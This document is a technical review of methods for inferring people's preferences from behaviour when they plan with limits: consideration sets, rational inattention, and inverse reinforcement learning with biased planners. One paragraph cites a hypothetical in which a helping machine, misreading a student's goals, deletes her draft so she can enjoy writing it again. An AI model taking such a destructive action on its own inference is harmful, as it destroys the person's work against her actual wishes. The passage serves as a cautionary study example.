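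To test the approach, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl had 149 Yale students each make 50 choices among products from the university bookstore. There were ten products, but each screen showed only some of them, at random prices. More expensive products were more likely to appear. The researchers then tried to infer the students' preferences and each product's chance of appearing from the 7,450 choices, without using the record of what was on the screen.

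A standard model that assumed the students could see all ten products estimated the effect of price on liking at −0.05. The estimate was −0.17 when the researchers used the record of what each student saw. The standard model underestimated the effect because expensive products appeared often, which made students seem more tolerant of high prices than they were. Two versions of the consideration model gave estimates of −0.20 and −0.16. At equal prices, the product that students liked most when they could see it ranked sixth in the standard model, and first and second in the two versions of the consideration model.

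The experiment convincingly shows that the statistics work, but the students overlooked products only because the screen left them out. The researchers chose the rule for which products appeared and built the same rule into the consideration model, so the experiment doesn't show that attention outside the laboratory follows this rule.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl use "attention" and "awareness" interchangeably, so their method, like the two before it, can identify unwanted options but can't tell unknown options from unnoticed ones. It also can't detect inattention that doesn't respond to prices. If the same 30% of drivers compared the two options regardless of the garage's price, both price changes would raise the car park's share to 21%. The two changes would also have equal effects if everyone compared, so the method couldn't tell these cases apart. The price test for a single driver fails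 for the same reason.

They applied the method to Medicare Part D, the US prescription drug insurance programme for older people, where more than 90% of members keep the same plan each year. One proposal would move people automatically into a cheaper plan and let them opt out. If members stay because switching would be a burden, most would opt out or be worse off. If they stay because they aren't paying attention, the policy could help them. The researchers found that many members weren't paying attention, but also that new plans were hard to get used to. Moving everyone would have had a negligible benefit on average, but moving only those who would save at least $300 would have had a large one. Whether people haven't noticed a better option or don't want it therefore affects which people a policy should help, as well as how.

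### Testing whether attention is worth its price

Unlike these methods, the theory of rational inattention requires people to allocate their attention well. In this theory, people decide how much to find out by weighing what they expect to gain against the effort of attending. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) sets out tests that apply whatever that effort may be.

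Suppose the garage and the car park now change their prices daily, each is cheaper half the time, and a display at the junction shows both prices. The difference is $1 on some days and $5 on others, and the driver knows in advance which kind of day it is. She picks the cheaper place on 80% of the $1 days and 70% of the $5 days. For one day of each kind, her expected saving is 1 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.7 = $4.30. If she swapped how carefully she reads the display on the two kinds of day, she would save 1 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.8 = $4.70. Her total effort would be the same, so no assumption about how much effort careful reading takes can justify her present habits.

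Caplin and Dean's condition rules out any such improvement from swapping attention among two or more decisions. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) shows that this condition is a special case of the general axiom of revealed preference, the standard test of whether someone's purchases are consistent with maximising a fixed utility function. A second condition requires her to make the best use of whatever she finds out. If she picked the cheaper place on only 30% of days, she would do better by always doing the opposite.

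Failing the test is strong evidence that an agent allocates attention badly, but passing is only weak evidence that she allocates it well. A driver who was right on 75% of both kinds of day would pass, although she might glance at the display out of habit and never adjust to the stakes. Accuracy that rises with the stakes is better evidence, because a driver with a fixed amount of attention for each decision would use all of it every time and be equally accurate on both kinds of day. Caplin and Dean found that participants in their experiments adjusted their attention to incentives in simple cases.

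To use the test, an observer needs a record of how often the person takes each action in each situation, and must know the true situation and what each outcome is worth to her. The test can therefore show whether a driver who wants to save money attends to prices sensibly, but not whether she wants to save money.

Rational inattention can also explain why someone never considers an option she knows about. In *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and John Leahy show that when learning about options takes effort, the best policy may be to consider only some of them. If the driver has found the $6 car park full whenever she tried it, she may reasonably stop checking. She will then keep driving past even after the owner adds a floor and there is always space, because she has no reason to look. She knows that the car park exists but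 not that it now has space, so a reminder wouldn't help her unless it mentioned the new floor.

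## Why can the same behaviour be explained by different limits and different rewards?

The observer could tell ignorance, inattention and indifference apart because he started with a short list of reasons why the driver might park in the garage. If he allows for any possible way of planning, he can't infer what she wants from anything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, and argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

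### One choice, four explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of her limits, habits and biases. A pair fits her behaviour if it produces the policy π that she follows:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

Their theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner that outputs π for every reward function satisfies this.

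Suppose the driver parks in the $8 garage every weekday and never in the $6 car park. The table gives four pairs that fit this behaviour. The first three apply the paper's "degenerate" pairs to her choice.

| How she plans | Reward for the garage | Reward for the car park | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Leaving her alone |
| Takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Sending her to the car park |
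| Parks in the garage whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Nothing makes a difference |
| Takes the higher reward, but never thinks of the car park | 0 | 1 | Reminding her of the car park |

All four theories predict that she parks in the garage every day, so an observer who starts out thinking that forgetfulness is nine times as likely as perversity will still think so after a thousand mornings. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, makes the general point that data can't change the relative probability of theories with identical predictions. This matters if the observer wants to help her rather than just predict where she parks.

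Watching her in other cities wouldn't help either, because each planner can include a rule for what she does there. The theorem already assumes the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

A helper that knows nothing about her rewards can't rule out a large loss. Suppose it must choose between two parking places for her, each worth between −1 and 1. If it always picks the garage, it could lose her 2 points compared with the better choice. If it tosses a coin, it loses her 1 point on average in the worst case, and no other rule does better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that, whatever the helper does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

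### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any pair that fits can generate the behaviour, by running the planner on the reward. The pair's program therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.
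2. Each degenerate pair needs only that program and a few extra lines, such as "give 1 point for doing what she does". The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
3. The pair that people would consider reasonable is probably much more complex. It has to specify how far she falls short of her own interests in every situation.

To illustrate the third step, they cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, whereas the degenerate pairs don't need to separate biases from preferences.

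The first two steps are proofs, given a suitable programming language, but the third is a conjecture with a gap. A pair can be complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If the driver's brain plans towards goals, the shortest program for her behaviour might contain that planner and those goals. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, since they contain the same program plus their extra lines.

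Even then, the reasonable pair has a close rival with the opposite reward, in which the sign of the reward is reversed and the planner reverses it back before planning. If the reversals take 10 bits, a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit makes the rival about a thousand times less likely. But the number of extra bits depends on the programming language. In a language whose basic operation is minimising, the reasonable pair might be the longer one. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their result fails in some languages, for instance one that abbreviates the reasonable pair to a single "0". But then the preference for the reasonable pair comes from the choice of language, and the driver's behaviour gives no reason to choose one language over another.

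If the complexity measure also counts running time, the planner that ignores rewards still does well, because it runs as fast as the behaviour itself. The other two degenerate pairs do well if the planner can read the program that computes the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people might want or what counts as planning well, which the observer can't derive from behaviour. They infer that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about what others prefer.

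### What resource rationality adds

Resource rationality is an assumption of this kind. It excludes the perverse planner as long as the penalty for thinking depends only on the thinking done, because someone who works out which option is best and then takes the worst could have got a better result from the same thinking.

Assuming that the agent is resource-rational doesn't exclude the other two degenerate pairs of planner and reward. Taking the garage without thinking is the best procedure for someone who values nothing, since any thinking would be wasted. A perfect planner who loves the garage is also resource-rational if thinking takes her no time or effort.

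The cost function brings back much of the original freedom. Suppose the driver uses procedure h, and write U for the average reward a procedure earns and C for what it costs her to run. She is resource-rational if every alternative h′ satisfies

$$C(h') - C(h) \;\ge\; U_R(h') - U_R(h)$$

The inequality means that any better-performing procedure must take extra effort worth at least as many points as it would gain her. If the car park is worth 2 points more to her than the garage, thinking of it must take at least 2 points more effort than driving to the garage as usual. For a difference of 50 points, it must take at least 50 points more. An observer who can choose any cost function for this effort can satisfy the inequality whatever reward he assumes, provided her brain can run the procedure that produced her behaviour. He can even keep the reversed reward from the table, in which case the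 driver dislikes the garage but finds it too much effort to think of anywhere else.

The assumption becomes informative once something restricts the costs. If the car park is directly in front of her with its price on display, considering it takes almost no effort. The left side of the inequality is then close to zero, so she must like the garage at least as much as the car park. This inference is valid only if she allocates her thinking well.

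Armstrong and Mindermann briefly consider a more ambitious version, in which biases are optimal uses of limited computation in the environment where people evolved. They think this could in theory provide a prior over planners, but expect it to be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

### Why the observer can only learn ratios

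Suppose the observer now fixes the form of the planner and of the cost function, and allows for some noise in which procedure she uses:

$$P(h) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{U_R(h) - C(h)}{\alpha}\right)$$

Multiply the reward, the cost of thinking and the temperature α by the same positive number k:

$$\frac{k\,U_R(h) - k\,C(h)}{k\,\alpha} = \frac{U_R(h) - C(h)}{\alpha}$$

Every probability stays the same. If she also makes Boltzmann-rational errors when carrying out a plan, her rationality parameter β must be divided by k, because β is an inverse temperature.

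In the maze with two obstacles, each step and each represented obstacle subtracted 1 point, and the temperature was 1. If all three numbers were 5 instead, the planner would attend to each obstacle just as often. We can therefore infer from her behaviour that she dislikes holding an obstacle in mind as much as walking one step, but not how strongly she dislikes either.

An observer who only wants to choose on her behalf can ignore this ambiguity, because multiplying all her rewards by a positive number doesn't change which option is best for her. But it matters when he compares people. Suppose one driver will read up to four parking listings to save $2 and another will read only two. The second may find reading twice as tiresome, or may care half as much about $2. To compare how tiresome they find reading, the observer has to make an assumption, such as that a dollar is worth the same to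 both.

### Known limits can still hide a reward

An observer who knows exactly how someone plans may still be unable to recover their reward. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies this problem for people who don't discount the future by a constant factor per step. It treats limited planning depth as a special case, in which rewards count fully up to some step and not at all afterwards.

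In one example, an agent decides whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30 and going home 0. The agent divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Before she joins, the full sequence is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home looks better. A resolute agent sticks to her first plan and exercises, a naive agent joins and then goes home, and a sophisticated agent never joins. An observer who sees somebody turn down the membership can't tell whether she foresaw that she wouldn't go or doesn't care about fitness.

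Skalse and Abate's theorems concern ambiguity that remains even when the observer knows which kind of agent he is watching. Take a planner who looks one step ahead and comes to a fork:

- On the left she gets 4 points, then chooses between 1 and 0.
- On the right she gets 3 points, then chooses between x + 1 and x.

At the fork she compares only 4 with 3. On the right-hand path she compares x + 1 with x, so the difference is always 1. Her behaviour is therefore the same for every x, even if she makes Boltzmann-rational errors and the observer watches her forever. But x determines which way she should go. When x is 0, going left earns 5 points and going right earns 4, but when x is 10, going right earns 14 and going left still earns 5.

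Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity is widespread. They assume that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, that the demonstrator makes Boltzmann-rational errors, and that the observer knows the environment, the discounting and her exact policy. For naive and sophisticated agents, the policy determines the reward except for changes that shift the value of every action in a state by the same amount, as x does on the right-hand path.

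They then ask whether the observer could use what he has learned to plan with a different discount function. If the two discount functions give the next step's reward different weights relative to the current one, then in nearly every environment, each reward function has another that produces the same behaviour under the first discount function but different behaviour under the second. If the discount functions differ only at later steps, the theorem guarantees such pairs of reward functions in at least one environment. This second case includes a planner who looks three steps ahead and an observer who wants to plan the whole route for her without discounting.

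These results show which explanations the observer can't rule out. They don't show how much the agent would lose if he chose the wrong one, or that a sensible prior over rewards would often lead him to it. The ambiguity is also harmless if he only wants to predict what the agent will do in the same environment.

### Varying the difficulty but not the value

An observer can sometimes separate reward from the cost of thinking by making the better option harder to find without making it any less valuable. Suppose the driver has an app that shows how many parking places are listed that morning. If she reads the whole list, she always finds one that saves her $2 and is as close to her office as the garage. The observer assumes that each listing takes the same effort to read. With v for the value of the saving, κ for the cost of each listing and n for the number of listings,

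$$P(\text{reads the list}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-(v - \kappa n)/\alpha\big)}$$

She reads lists of two places on 88% of days. The table shows three explanations that fit this equally well, with the value and cost measured in units of the temperature.

| Value of the saving | Cost per listing | Two listings | Four listings | Six listings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 4 | 1 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
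| 12 | 5 | 88% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

A second list length distinguishes them. If she reads lists of six on 12% of days, the saving is worth as much to her as the effort of reading four listings, which puts that effort at $0.50 per listing. Lists of four can then be used to test the model, which predicts that she will read them on half of days.

The saving has to stay fixed as the length of the list varies. Longer lists usually contain better bargains, and an observer who ignored this would underestimate how much effort reading takes. The method also assumes that the driver allocates her attention well. If she opened the app on 88% of days out of habit, however long the list was, her behaviour would fit the first row perfectly, and the observer would wrongly conclude that she finds reading effortless and values the saving only modestly. Varying the saving as well would reveal the habit.

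### Other information that breaks ties

If an observer pays a person for performance in a task, he knows roughly what she wants there and can infer how she plans. He can then use what he inferred about her planning to interpret her choices in tasks where he doesn't know what she wants, as some algorithms do. This works only if she plans the same way in both tasks, and someone who looks three steps ahead in a laboratory game may not do so on her commute.

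Observing her in several environments helps once he has restricted how she might plan. For example, if she looks one step ahead, he could offer her a direct choice at the fork between the best rewards at the ends of the two paths. She would then compare 1 with x + 1, and her choices would reveal x.

A new situation can also separate what an agent wants from what it believes. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who stays in with a strong hand that can lose only if her opponent Bob holds two particular cards. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker, or she may want Bob to win and have judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. The two rewards are exact opposites, yet both explain her choice. If Alice could see that Bob's hand was weaker, she would stay in only if she wanted to win money, and would fold if she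 wanted Bob to win. An observer could also try to find out whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob. Rawat and Rust report that relatively little research has examined whether poor choices come from an inability to optimise or from irrational beliefs.

The driver's statements about herself are also evidence. "I forgot about the car park" supports inattention as the explanation, but only if he assumes that her statements reflect what she wants and thinks. Without that assumption, her words are just more behaviour that different combinations of limits and rewards could explain. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's accounts of their own values change with even the order of the questions.

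### People who want the same thing but plan differently

The observer can also compare people who share a goal but have different limits. Suppose two people with the same reward function come to a fork like the earlier one. One plans one step ahead and the other plans to the end. If he knows which is which, he should follow the one who looks further. If he doesn't, and one goes left while the other goes right, either direction could be better:

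| Left: first reward, then the best one after it | Right: first reward, then the best one after it | Who looks further ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 4, then 1 | 3, then 11 | The person who goes right |
| 3, then 11 | 4, then 1 | The person who goes left |

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study the general version of this problem, using each person's discount factor to represent how far ahead they plan. Earlier work had shown that an observer can recover the reward two people share, up to a constant, if their discount factors are known and different and they choose with some randomness. Yao and colleagues show that if the observer gets the discount factors wrong, either no reward fits both people or exactly one does (up to a constant), and that one may be false. A good fit therefore doesn't prove that the discount factors are right.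 In their experiments with more than two people, however, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward to fit everyone.

The same idea can apply to a single person. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a person's reward stays the same while her planning depth changes with the situation.

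### Keeping every reward that fits

Instead of choosing one explanation, an observer can keep every reward that is compatible with the behaviour. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for several imperfect demonstrators who share a reward. They don't model why anyone makes mistakes. They need only an upper bound ε on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible result, and keep the rewards r for which

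$$\max_{d}\; r \cdot d \;-\; r \cdot d_k \;\le\; \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every demonstrator } k$$

Here d_k is the share of time that demonstrator k spends on each action in each state, with later steps discounted, and the maximum is over all behaviour the environment allows. The rewards are never negative and add up to 1. Without a fixed scale, the bounds would be meaningless, because doubling every reward doubles every shortfall.

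Suppose the driver always uses the garage and is known to be within 0.2 of the best result. The car park's reward can then be anything from 0 to 0.6, with the garage getting the rest. A colleague with the same preferences always uses the car park and is also within 0.2 of the best result, so the car park's reward must be at least 0.4. Together, their choices narrow the range to between 0.4 and 0.6, although either of them may be making the worse choice.

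New demonstrators can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. The researchers prove that the set shrinks when a new demonstrator tries something nobody else has tried and has a small enough bound. They also show that the observer can come close to the rewards under which the optimal behaviour is optimal, without seeing anyone behave nearly optimally. This requires that for every badly wrong reward, some demonstrator's bound is tight enough to rule it out. All the results assume the bounds are true.

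In a simulated test, demonstrators crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, some of which were shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal and planned as though the others didn't exist, so none was close to optimal. The researchers measured how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short under the reward the method inferred. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. It barely changed for maximum-entropy IRL, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that approach fits the reward to the pooled behaviour of demonstrators who mostly miss the portals.

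The set of rewards that could explain the behaviour always includes one that gives every action the same value, since all behaviour is optimal under it. To avoid choosing that reward, the researchers pick the one under which the demonstrators most outperform some behaviour they assume to be much worse. This is another assumption about what people want, and it rules out the explanation that the driver values nothing.

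The observer also needs a way to set the bounds. A bound of 1 excludes no reward, much like an unlimited cost of thinking, while a bound that is too small can exclude the true reward. When the bounds are unknown, the researchers suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while checking how well the learned reward performs. This check requires some independent evidence of what the demonstrators want.

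## Which methods learn planning limits and rewards together, and how well do they work?

Attention-aware inverse planning takes the rewards as given. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) instead modelled the planner with a neural network and tried to estimate both the rewards and the planning limits from the same behaviour. Later methods assume more about how people plan and learn less of this from data.

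### A neural network as the planner

Suppose a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but finishes late because she underestimated the work. An observer who instead attributed the delay to a preference for immediate rewards might conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing. Shah and colleagues point out that a machine designed to help her, acting on this conclusion, might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

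If a network learns from data how a demonstrator plans, the observer doesn't have to pick a planning bias in advance. The observer still needs some assumptions, because with a flexible enough model of planning, any reward can fit the demonstrator's behavior. Shah and colleagues assume that the demonstrator plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assume either that the observer knows her rewards in some of the tasks or that she is close to optimal.

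Their network takes a map and a reward as input and gives the probability of each action in each square. Its layers approximate the repeated updates that solve Bellman's equation. The observer wants to minimise the mismatch between the network's actions and hers:

$$\text{mismatch} = \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(w_i, r_i),\, \pi_i\big)$$

For each task i, w is the map, r is the reward and π is the demonstrator's policy. The network f has adjustable settings θ, and the penalty 𝓛 shrinks as f gives more probability to the demonstrator's actions. The observer can reduce 𝓛 by adjusting θ, which changes how the network plans, or r, which changes the reward it plans for.

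If he knows some of the rewards, he proceeds in two steps:

1. On the tasks with known rewards, adjust θ until the network acts as she does.
2. Keep θ fixed, and adjust the rewards of the remaining tasks until the network acts as she does there too.

If he knows none of them, he relies on her being close to optimal:

1. Invent random tasks and rewards, and train the network to imitate an optimal planner on them.
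2. Keep θ fixed, and find rewards that roughly explain her behaviour.
3. Adjust θ and the rewards together from that starting point.

The starting point steers training away from the perverse planner, which would fit her behaviour just as well with the opposite reward.

The researchers tested both procedures on simulated demonstrators in 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties and moves sometimes slipped sideways. One demonstrator was optimal and five were biased. The myopic one saw only nearby rewards. Two were hyperbolic discounters, one naive and one sophisticated. The overconfident one underestimated the risk of slipping and walked close to penalties, while the underconfident one took long detours around them. Each of the six also had a version that chose actions with Boltzmann-rational noise.

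The researchers scored each inferred reward by finding the optimal plan for it and measuring how much of the highest possible true reward that plan earned. The table averages their results over the demonstrators with and without random error.

| What the observer assumes about the planner | Six without random error | Six with random error | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
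| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network that learns from tasks with known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network that starts out optimal and then learns | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact calculation for a near-optimal planner | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Both learning methods beat both fixed assumptions on average, but much of the gain comes from learning whether the demonstrator errs at random. An observer who already knew this could assume an optimal planner for the first group and a Boltzmann-rational one for the second, and would average 85.7%, almost as much as the network that starts as an optimal planner and then learns.

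Training on known rewards helped more when a demonstrator had both a bias and random errors. For the noisy naive and sophisticated discounters, the network trained this way earned over 98% of the possible reward, compared with 77% and 75%, respectively, under the assumption of Boltzmann rationality. The network had evidently learned something systematic about how these demonstrators planned.

Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that replacing an exact calculation with a network loses far more than learning the planner gains. For an optimal demonstrator, the exact calculation scored 98.1% and the two learned planners 86.9% and 88.5%. The exact calculation also had the best average across the six demonstrators without random error, even though five of them were biased. But the conclusion doesn't hold for demonstrators who also erred at random, where the exact calculation did far worse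 than the learned planners.

The test also made bias easier to overcome, because a demonstrator who takes an odd route to the best square still shows the observer where that square is. The observer also had more data than any real person provides. He saw the demonstrator's complete policy on 8,000 maps and, in the first procedure, knew the rewards for 7,000 of them.

### Good predictions from a useless reward

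The same experiments show that a method's accuracy at predicting actions can be a poor measure of how well it infers rewards. The researchers skipped the first two steps of the second procedure and trained the network and the rewards together from scratch. They then moved the walls, kept the rewards where they were, and tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's actions. The version trained from scratch predicted best for all 12 demonstrators, even though the rewards it inferred were almost worthless.

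| Method, with the optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted on new maps | Share of possible reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Network and rewards trained together from scratch | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Network that starts out optimal and then learns | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Exact calculation for a near-optimal planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The methods that predicted actions better inferred the reward less accurately. Prediction is hard even for an observer who knows the reward, because several actions are often equally good. This doesn't explain the first row, where the network predicted well but learned a poor reward. Its planner and reward together reproduced the behaviour, but the reward was meaningless with any other planner.

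An observer could reasonably use the network trained from scratch to forecast someone's next move, but not to decide how to help them. Better prediction, even on maps the method hasn't seen, is therefore weak evidence of a better estimate of the reward. Most later studies measure only prediction.

### Learning how long a search runs

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives up most of the network's flexibility. It assumes that the kind of search the demonstrator runs is known, and estimates only how long she runs it. This inference budget is hidden and can change from one decision to the next.

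In the two mazes used earlier to criticise the Boltzmann-rational model, the agent took the better goal every time in the easy maze and 5 times out of 10 in the hard one. Suppose a search finds the better goal after exploring 5 squares in the easy maze and 50 in the hard one. If the agent explores 10 squares half the time and 100 squares the other half, it will find the better goal every time in the easy maze and half the time in the hard one. The observed choices are about 75 times as probable under this search model as under the Boltzmann-rational model with the best single rationality parameter.

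A dislike of the corridor in the hard maze explained the same choices nearly as well as the budget model did. The observer can exclude this explanation only by assigning rewards to goals and not to corridors. Jacob and colleagues do this in their own maze experiment, where the unknown rewards belong to the exits.

The observer doesn't see the budget behind any action, so he adds up the possibilities. He looks for the reward and the budget probabilities that make everybody's actions most likely:

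$$\max_{\theta,\,\eta}\; \sum_i \sum_{(s,a) \in D_i} \log \sum_{b} p(b \mid \eta_i)\; \pi(a \mid s;\, R_\theta,\, b)$$

D is the recorded behaviour of person or group i, and b is a budget of search steps. Everyone shares the reward R, which has parameters θ, while η describes how often each person or group uses each budget. The last factor is the probability that a planner with reward R who stops after b steps would take action a.

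Running a separate search for every possible budget would be slow. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using anytime algorithms, which can stop at any point and return an answer. A single run with the largest budget therefore also produces the results for every smaller one. To test budgets of 1 to 20 steps, the observer runs one 20-step search and records the preferred action after each step, whereas separate searches would take 210 steps in total.

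### Budgets in mazes, colours and chess

In the maze experiment, five simulated agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead and used the distances and rewards of five exits to estimate how promising each position was. The method recovered these budgets almost perfectly. It predicted 44% of the agents' actions in new positions, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann-rational model and 16% for a model that always searched 20 steps. The Boltzmann-rational model's rationality parameters didn't differ significantly between the five agents.

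The comparison heavily favours the new method because its own planner generated the data. The method was given the search procedure and the form of the agents' estimates, and only had to infer the parameter values. Even so, it mispredicted more than half the actions. The researchers attribute these mistakes to errors in the inferred rewards, since the inferred budgets were nearly right, but some must also come from unpredictable randomness in the agents' choices. They don't report how close the inferred rewards were to the true ones, so the result is good evidence that the method can recover budgets but doesn't show how well it recovers rewards.

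Their second test used 46,994 rounds from 948 games that people had played online. In each round, a speaker sees three colours and describes one so that a listener can pick it out. A speaker who reasons about the listener may call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is a more obvious purple. The budget is the number of steps of such reasoning, and the observer must infer which colour the speaker meant.

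The method had a clear advantage in the maze, but almost none in its only test that involved inferring what real people meant. With separate budgets estimated for players of different skill, it identified the right colour 84.0% of the time, against 83.9% for a model with a fitted rationality parameter. With separate budgets estimated for rounds of different difficulty, it did worse than that model, scoring 82.7% against 83.5%. A model with no reasoning about the listener scored 83.3%.

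The inferred budgets made more sense than the fitted rationality parameters. According to the budgets, speakers reasoned about their listeners only in the hardest rounds, and the weakest players never did. This looks like a sensible use of effort, since an obvious colour needs no clever description. But it is only weak evidence that people save their effort for hard cases, because the model for difficulty predicted less well.

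The third test used online chess. The planner was Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time, guided by a network's initial estimate of which moves are good. The budget is the number of positions it explores. The method predicted 44.17% of 12,040 moves when the researchers grouped players by rating. The best existing approach, which estimates how strongly players stick to their first impression of which moves are good, predicted 43.77%. A network that imitated human moves without search predicted 42.06%.

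The gain over the existing approach is small, about 48 moves, but it may well be real, because it appeared again when the researchers grouped games by the opponent's rating or by the time allowed. The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. Any limited planner would search more when given more time. The budgets may rise with the opponent's rating because people think harder against strong players, or only because strong players tend to face each other.

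The chess experiment also doesn't test whether the method can learn rewards and limits together. The players were presumably all trying to win, and the researchers learned how good each position was from about six million other moves before they estimated any budgets. In all three tests, the model draws budgets at random from a distribution. It represents people's limits without assuming that they use their budgets well.

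### Agents who search a little and then act

An observer can infer goals by assuming that agents plan with a random search budget, without estimating each agent's own limits. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that draws a budget, searches until the budget runs out, carries out the partial plan and then searches again. The observer keeps a set of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan, and extends them only as new actions arrive, so it never has to solve the whole task for every goal. The researchers report that this was more accurate than Bayesian IRL in many settings and often needed far less computation. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added slips of action and confusions about the goal, and compared the model with human observers.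 In one maze, an agent wastes a key on the first of two doors that guard a red gem and can no longer reach it. Both people and the model recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, whereas a Boltzmann-rational observer shifted towards a yellow gem that was still within reach. Across 16 such scenes, the model's inferences correlated at 0.87 with the average judgements of 18 people. It did slightly worse than simpler models on scenes that contained only slips of action.

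### Choosing a horizon

A simpler way to represent limited planning is a single number for how far ahead the demonstrator looks. In *Between Imitation and Intention Learning*, MacGlashan and Littman search for a reward that would lead a planner that looks h steps ahead and replans after every move to act as the demonstrator did. The method becomes imitation when there is no lookahead, because the reward then just encodes which action the demonstrator prefers in each state, and it becomes ordinary IRL when the horizon is long enough.

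They set the horizon by hand to save computation, and their demonstrator planned optimally. In a 30-by-30 grid with obstacles, they trained on four demonstrated paths, then tested the result from two new starting points and with the goal moved.

| Horizon | Obstacles hit in the three tests | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | Failed all three | 0.40 seconds |
| 1 step | 2, 3 and 2 | 0.83 seconds |
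| 6 steps | 2, 1 and 1 | 1.68 seconds |
| 45 steps | 0, 0 and 0 | 8.0 seconds |

Although the planner looked only six steps ahead, it reached a distant goal every time because the learned reward made up for its short planning horizon. This reward no longer described what the demonstrator wanted. Her true reward was zero on empty squares and positive only at the goal, while the learned reward rose gradually along the way, much like the value function of the true task.

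On the grid with the café, an observer could explain the walk through the gap in the same way. He could assume that the woman looks one step ahead and give each square a reward equal to its true value, which is −4 at the start, −3 on the next square and so on. She would then follow the best route to the café, so he would predict her perfectly while the gap stayed open. But if somebody bricked up the gap, he would predict from the same rewards that she walks to the wall and stays there. With a reward for reaching the café and full planning, he would predict that she goes round the top.

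Yao and colleagues instead estimate a shared reward and a separate discount factor for each person, but a good fit doesn't prove that the estimated factors are right.

### When a short horizon only prevents overfitting

An observer can also infer a short horizon from a demonstrator who plans far ahead. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) simulated experts who planned optimally with a discount factor of 0.99 and let the observer choose a discount factor along with the reward. The factor that best reproduced the experts' actions was below 0.99 in all four tasks, for both IRL algorithms and every amount of data they tried.

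Xu and colleagues explain this as a defence against overfitting. They prove a bound on how much worse the learned policy can be than the expert's, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}} \;+\; \frac{\gamma_0-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max}$$

The expert's discount factor is γ₀, and the observer's is γ. The observer has seen N actions, there are |S| states, and the largest possible reward for one step is R_max. |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be optimal at discount factor γ, under a restriction on the rewards. The first term grows with γ because a larger γ allows more policies, which makes it easier to fit a few observations with the wrong one. The second term is the loss from planning too short-sightedly, and it vanishes when γ reaches γ₀. The γ that best balances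 the two terms can therefore be lower than γ₀.

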